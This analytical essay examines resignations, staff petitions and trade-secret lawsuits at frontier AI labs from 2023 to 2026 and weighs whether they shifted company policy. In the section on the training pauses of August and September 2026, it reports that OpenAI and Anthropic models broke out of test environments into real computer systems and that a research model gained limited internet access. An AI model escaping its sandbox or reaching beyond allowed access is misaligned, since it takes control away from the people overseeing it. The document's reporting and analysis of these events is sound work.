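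| Noam Shazeer goes from Google to OpenAI, June 2026 | None | No |
| John Jumper goes from Google to Anthropic, June 2026 | None reported | No |
| Lilian Weng goes from Thinking Machines to OpenAI, July 2026 | Health, and a wish for a more focused role | No |

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei defended exit over voice in general terms, saying that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to go and pursue one's own. Several of OpenAI's policy staff went to Anthropic too, including their director, Jack Clark. OpenAI then hired other people who cared about safety, among them Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, so it still had critics after Anthropic's founders left. Both had also left by mid-2024.

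The drawback of the Anthropic founders' departure from OpenAI became clearer in November 2023, when OpenAI's board considered bringing them back through a merger. If they had still been senior executives there, the board might have had a successor to Sam Altman whom researchers would follow. But by founding Anthropic, they gave safety-minded researchers another place to build frontier models, which made it easier for people like Leike to leave OpenAI.

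Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, shows that the mobility that allows people to start a new company also makes it hard for that company to survive. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, report that at least two more researchers were leaving in the same week as Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the departures had more to do with money than anything else, and that OpenAI was offering some people "insane packages" to return.

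Kahn and Goldman also point to new labs' trouble getting as many chips as established ones, and to earlier frustration about what products Thinking Machines would make. The former researcher suggested that OpenAI had seen a chance to hurt Murati's fund-raising. If so, an established lab can weaken a company founded by its former employees by hiring away its staff. A threat to leave and found a rival then has less force, since the lab's leadership can hope to hire back some of the founders within a year or two.

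As quoted in RTTNews' *Gemini AI Project Co-Lead Noam Shazeer Leaves Google To Join OpenAI*, Shazeer's announcement praised his colleagues at Google and contained no complaint. His earlier departure in 2021 was related to how Google made decisions. According to Fortune, he had helped build its first chatbot based on a large language model and left in frustration because the company was slow to turn it into a product. Someone who trusted Google's caution at the time would have wanted its leaders to ignore him.

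People may leave for reasons they do not announce. A researcher who moves to a rival lab because they distrust their old lab's leaders has little to gain by saying so in public. Axios reports that ideological differences can matter as much as money, but when a rival has just offered a large sum, leaders may assume that the researcher left for the money.

### Lawsuits over trade secrets

California refuses to enforce almost all noncompete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor for a time after they leave. Companies there can still sue over trade secrets that departing employees take to a competitor. xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, claiming that OpenAI had poached its engineers and encouraged them to bring confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims in February 2026 and again in June. She found that xAI had at most described OpenAI passively receiving information,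 which the law does not forbid (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). xAI is appealing, and OpenAI wants it to pay more than $1 million in legal costs.

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates, according to Axios. Axios counts more than 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI. If Apple wins, labs may become more careful about what they ask in interviews, and perhaps about hiring whole teams from one competitor.

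So far these suits have done little to reduce mobility. They mainly affect people who move to a rival, whereas forfeited equity most affects those who leave the industry. Still, a researcher at the centre of a case may face years of legal trouble even if the new employer wins, which could deter others from moving, whatever their reasons.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, calls on the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work to leave. He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the claim that each company must win because its rivals would be worse, since he thinks none of them is prepared to build frontier AI systems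 safely.

Bengio quotes Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who stayed at Anthropic. According to Coxon, they had accepted that the AI race was happening and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could. If this is accurate, a lab's internal critics can stop objecting while they still work there.

The fullest case for staying is *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains his decision to join the company. Carlsmith is nearly as alarmed as Bengio. He thinks that AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company has an adequate plan for preventing this, and that a wiser world would not yet allow any of them to build superintelligence.

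Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway because he thinks a frontier lab can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as showing other companies how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of any danger it finds, and supporting regulation. He also wanted to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave. He argues that one person's work at a company may make things better even if the company does more harm than good overall.

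He acknowledges that working at a lab might bias his views, so he planned to stay in touch with people who disagree and to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably. Anthropic agreed that he could write about AI without its approval, except about his work there. He has no real answer to the worry that Anthropic already employs too large a share of the people who care about safety, and he accepts that he is adding to that share. He says he will leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake.

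Carlsmith wrote before the Hugging Face break-in of 2026 and Bengio wrote after it, so they had different evidence to consider. They also disagree about whether safety work inside a lab mostly reduces danger or mostly helps the lab carry on. Someone who thinks it mostly reduces danger should want safety researchers to stay, at least while they have some influence. If it mostly helps the lab carry on, there is more reason to want them to leave, and the lab might then find it harder to reassure customers and regulators.

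The argument for leaving is stronger for researchers who make models more capable than for safety researchers. If a capabilities researcher leaves the industry, the lab progresses a little more slowly until it finds a replacement, whereas a lab that loses a safety researcher may progress at the same speed with less safety work. Bengio addresses both groups but does not distinguish between them.

He also asks people to leave, but doesn't suggest that they first threaten to leave unless something changes. With a wave of such departures, the labs would lose some work and the public might be alarmed, but the people leaving would give up the bargaining power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. Several hundred researchers would put more pressure on their lab by promising to resign unless it accepted, say, outside inspection than by leaving one by one.

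Researchers who leave frontier companies could work for LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to try to build AI that is safe by design. As its founder, he has an interest in persuading researchers to move, though not an obvious financial one. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero. OpenAI's stock pay averages $1.5 million a year, so $200 million would match it for about 130 people for one year and leave nothing for computers. LawZero can therefore hire people willing to earn much less, but it cannot yet offer most frontier researchers a comparable alternative. Bengio says there is a plan to secure billions more.

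In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes safety researchers who feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. Benton chose to work for METR, which evaluates AI systems. He thinks the public is unlikely to demand restraint while it cannot see what happens inside the labs, and he hopes independent assessment will change that.

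Someone who leaves a lab for an evaluator such as METR brings knowledge that helps the evaluator examine labs, and does not strengthen a competitor. But METR sees only what the companies agree to show it. It also needs people inside the companies who are willing to explain what they know, so Benton's new job will be easier if some of his former colleagues stay.

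## What have resignations and staff letters changed since 2023?

Resignations and staff letters since 2023 have probably influenced the political positions of frontier labs, but there is little evidence that they have affected when labs train or release models. OpenAI's staff publicly threatened in November 2023 to leave together unless their demands were met, but employees in the best-known cases since then have not publicly made such a threat. Instead, some resigned and then explained why, while others signed letters and kept their jobs.

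| Case | What they wanted | Form of pressure | What leaders did next | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever leave OpenAI, May 2024 | Higher priority for safety (Leike) | Resignation | Disbanded their team; the board set up a safety committee | Bad publicity, a new model in training |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing specific | Resignation | No known change | |
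| Zoë Hitzig leaves OpenAI, February 2026 | No adverts in ChatGPT | Resignation | Kept the adverts | |
| OpenAI and Google staff write about military AI, February 2026 | No mass surveillance or weapons that kill without human oversight | Letter, no threat to leave | OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract, then tightened it | Public backlash |
| Caitlin Kalinowski leaves OpenAI, March 2026 | More deliberation over that contract | Resignation | No known change | |
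| OpenAI staff criticise Greg Brockman's political donations, 2026 | No money for opponents of regulation | Open criticism | Brockman held back $25 million | A consumer boycott |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Government help to make a slowdown possible | Petition, no threat to leave | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Their leaders already agreed |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | An end to the race | Resignation | No known change | |
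| David Robinson leaves OpenAI, by October 2026 | A more careful culture | Resignation | Announced stricter reviews | Earlier safety incidents |

Any of these people may have threatened to resign in private before doing so, or instead of doing so.

### The departures from OpenAI's safety teams in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Sutskever and Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024. Leike complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Fortune later reported that the team had never received the computing power.

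The resignations did not help the remaining members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company disbanded that same month. OpenAI disbanded another team in October, when Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for human-level AI, left after more than six years. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) treats the loss of the Superalignment team as sufficient evidence for the claim in the title.

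Leike's complaint may have led to one lasting change. Less than two weeks later, on 28 May, OpenAI's board set up the safety and security committee that has since asked twice for a model to be delayed. But OpenAI was also facing bad publicity over its exit agreements that month and had just begun training its next frontier model, either of which could also have prompted the decision. Altman was one of the committee's first members, so it did not at first look like much of a concession to his critics.

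Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, told Fortune (2024) he suspected that many safety researchers were leaving for the same reason he had, because they thought the company was fairly close to human-level AI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish. Each researcher who left over this made it a little easier for those staff to prevail. Hirschman worried about this kind of loss of voice.

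### Early 2026

Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, and Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in the same week of February 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes Sharma's farewell as a two-page letter with footnotes, in which he wrote of "interconnected crises" and constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He planned to study poetry and made no demands of Anthropic's leaders.

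Hitzig made a much more specific objection in a New York Times article, to the adverts that OpenAI was introducing in ChatGPT. Users had confided in the chatbot in a way they had not confided in anything before it, and she expected advertising revenue to give the company strong reasons to break its own rules. OpenAI replied that it would label the adverts and that they would not influence answers. It did not withdraw them, which is what one would expect if its leaders compared the costs, since giving up a source of revenue would have cost far more than replacing one researcher. That same week, it emerged that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, whose job was to keep the company's work true to its mission.

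Later in February, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. Employees of OpenAI and Google responded with a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", opposing the use of their companies' AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that can kill without human oversight, as Lee (2026) reported for Business Insider. They did not threaten to resign. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon within days. After employees and the public criticised the contract, OpenAI amended it to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans.

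Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on 7 March, saying that surveillance and autonomous weapons had deserved more deliberation. Her resignation came after the amendment and so cannot have caused it, but fear of such resignations might have.

Curi reports that researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the dispute. If so, this was a stronger form of influence than a letter, because the leaders had to consider whether their own scientists would accept the terms. But Anthropic's leaders had themselves refused to drop the limits. Resistance from staff may even have helped them, since a negotiator who would lose researchers by giving way has a good excuse to refuse.

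### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

The petition of July 2026 had more signatures than any other staff letter in this record, but its signatories were not in dispute with their employers. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. Their one request was for the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

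Counts of signatories differ because people kept signing. The petition had 1,134 on 28 July, the day it appeared, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Its page soon listed 1,171, and Willison (2026) found 1,324 there by 2 August. Even 1,324 is only a quarter of the number of people Anthropic alone employed that November, whereas 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter.

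Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed the petition, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the petition as companies, thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

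The leaders may have joined in because so many of their staff felt strongly, and OpenAI may have helped with the wording to make sure it could accept the result. But the leaders gave up very little, because a chief executive who supports a slowdown that governments would impose on everyone doesn't have to slow down until governments impose it.

The government was not immediately persuaded. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September "We can't pause", arguing that China would not. Later that month the United States and China began a dialogue on AI, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered on 29 September. The dialogue was a step towards the kind of international effort the signatories wanted, but there is no evidence that they brought it about.

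### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Coxon gave up more than most people who resign in protest. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, as he told Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which he was also criticising, so he stood to lose money if investors took the warning seriously. He was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, so no rival would make up the loss.

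Coxon's accusation was narrower than the headlines implied. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, although Curi writes that he blasted the company's safety practices. Coxon expected Anthropic to compromise because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he called on other staff to rethink their work, but he did not identify a decision for Anthropic to reverse.

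Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing AI systems, was among the colleagues who supported Coxon. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, Anthropic's leaders already believed what Coxon was telling them. Nolan reports that Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A resignation can alert executives to a danger they have overlooked, but it is less likely to persuade executives who see the danger and think that stopping alone would make it worse.

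The post with Coxon's warning had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios, a day after he resigned. Anthropic made no known policy change in response.

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned after three and a half years at the company, and on 3 October he published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought that frontier labs needed the rigour of a nuclear plant and that OpenAI moved too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care. He blamed the culture, which he told NPR was "broken", rather than a missing rule (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

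OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, it said it would now require safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. This resembles what Robinson was asking for, and nuclear plants have long relied on safety cases. But OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to tighten its reviews by then, and outsiders can't tell from a new procedure whether the culture has changed.

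### Brockman's second donation

Employees' best claim to have won a concession involves Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections). It campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). The group had said that Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna would give it $25 million in each of 2025 and 2026. Some OpenAI employees saw this as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, although Brockman said he was giving the money in a personal capacity.

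In June 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that a group he had donated to had "become so much of a distraction for people here". He added that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The message became public only at the end of September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his decision to pressure from employees.

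Brockman's message supports that view, since he mentioned the effect on staff privately, to colleagues. But he might have changed his mind for other reasons and still presented the decision to them as a kindness. Leading the Future had said in February that the money would arrive by the end of March. It was already late, so Brockman may have been having doubts for months.

Customers were putting pressure on him too. QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, claimed 700,000 pledges by mid-June, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). QuitGPT says in *Bleeding the Future* that it has also assembled more than 50 groups to urge politicians to refuse the super PAC's money. In July, a group of OpenAI employees promised more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. The Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside the company had led to the reversal,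 which seems the most reasonable reading.

The concession was easy. Brockman saved $25 million, and OpenAI did not have to delay or change a product. The company had already distanced itself from groups like Leading the Future in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which Jason Kwon previewed for employees on 1 June. Leading the Future had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and could manage without a second gift.

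Brockman also did not promise to stop giving. 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a Taiwanese report from late October, describes a $25 million donation by the couple to the group, but this may be the donation they made in 2025.

### OpenAI's support for state laws

Employees also told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with legislators in several states. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had a lot of internal debate, but that the speed of its technology's progress ultimately drove its positions. The company would have reason to say this even if staff had forced the change, because admitting it would encourage them to try again.

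OpenAI was less accommodating outside California. In September, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member critical of the industry, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts. If OpenAI had supported audits in California mainly to keep its researchers, opposing them in Massachusetts would have been risky, because the same researchers could see it doing so. The difference makes more sense if the company judges each bill by its terms and its chances of passing. Curi's sources close to the labs similarly say that executives now regard some regulation as inevitable and want to make it as favourable as possible.

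Staff may still have had some influence in California. When a company changes its position at the last moment, its staff and leaders may have disagreed until then, and employees who wanted the bill would have found it easier to persuade leaders once it looked likely to pass.

### The training pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. PBS reported that both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they improved monitoring and safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained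 limited access to the internet.

Incidents explain the summer's pauses better than growing concern does, since each pause followed an incident and the companies said they needed the time to deal with it. Axios attributes OpenAI's pause to the break-in at Hugging Face. Nolan describes the pauses as partly a response to growing concern, of which the July petition was one sign, but the petition's signatories had not asked for a pause. Coxon resigned too late to have influenced the August pause. He left 12 days before the September pause began, but the research model's internet access was a much more immediate reason for it.

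OpenAI also limited what it gave up. On 28 August, ten days after announcing the first pause, it began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. It released Astra the following week.

Researchers could still have influenced how the company reacted. Without worried colleagues, executives might have repaired the test environment and carried on. On 6 September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He quit over Altman's dismissal in 2023, so Altman knows he is willing to leave. But Pachocki now helps to run the company, and there is no sign that he threatened to leave this time.

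### Did researchers or events move the executives?

Curi argues that some researchers have become nearly as influential as Altman or Amodei in setting the terms of the debate over AI safety. She writes that any deal the companies make with the government or one another will have to satisfy their top scientists. A source close to the Trump administration complained to her that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner, citing a safety accord it had just signed with the president. Someone frustrated by OpenAI's changes of position might well exaggerate the researchers' part in them.

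The main difficulty is separating the petition's effect from the effects of other events. *AISN #78*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a single month in which the public learned of the escaped models, lab employees published their petition, and people across the United States protested against data centres. An executive who became friendlier to regulation that summer had several good reasons to do so, and the order of events doesn't show which of them mattered.

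What the companies conceded is better evidence of who influenced them than when they conceded it. Protesters wanted fewer data centres, whereas worried researchers wanted audits, better monitoring and the means to slow down. OpenAI gave ground on audits and transparency while the industry went on building data centres. This is only weak evidence that the researchers had influence, because the incidents were also a reason to accept audits, and audits cost much less than forgoing computing power. Researchers may have influenced what OpenAI was prepared to concede even if outside events determined the timing.

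An unspoken threat to leave could have influenced executives in any of these cases. When a researcher whom three rivals would hire criticises a donation on Slack, an executive may think of resignation even if nobody mentions it. The OpenAI investor who told Curi that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep top researchers was describing this kind of pressure. Messages and testimony from the lawsuit over OpenAI show that executives feared losing staff in 2023. The closest evidence of that fear in later cases is Brockman's remark about distraction, but he was talking about people being unhappy at work rather than leaving.

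OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October 2026, which is some evidence that the unspoken threat of researchers quitting is not strong. If executives had feared that their researchers would walk out over safety, the dismissals would have been a considerable risk at a time when the company was already under scrutiny. They may have judged that most researchers would accept their explanation, or that those who cared most about safety had already left.

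### The cases that make the news

This record includes only cases that journalists heard about, which probably makes staff look less successful than they are, because people who get what they want seldom resign or go to the press. Suppose employees at a lab seriously object to 40 decisions in a year, and leadership gives way on 15. If only one of those 15 concessions leaks, while five of the 25 rejected objections end in a public resignation, a newspaper reader would know of six disputes and conclude that staff win 17% of the time. The true figure would be 38%.

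Other biases work in the opposite direction. Reporters may give staff too much credit when a concession becomes public, because a story in which employees defeat their boss is more appealing than one in which a boss changes his mind for several reasons. They may also find a protest where there wasn't one. Tech Brew grouped the resignations of Sharma and Hitzig with those of Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two co-founders of xAI who left in the same week, and saw ethical concerns as what they had in common. But Wu and Ba said friendly goodbyes, and Elon Musk suggested that he had pushed them out.

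Even among real protests, the attention a resignation gets is a poor guide to its importance. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had been saying what Coxon said, in one form or another, long before he did. Many of them must have resigned without drawing the attention of 115 million people, as he did, and some may have influenced their former executives more.
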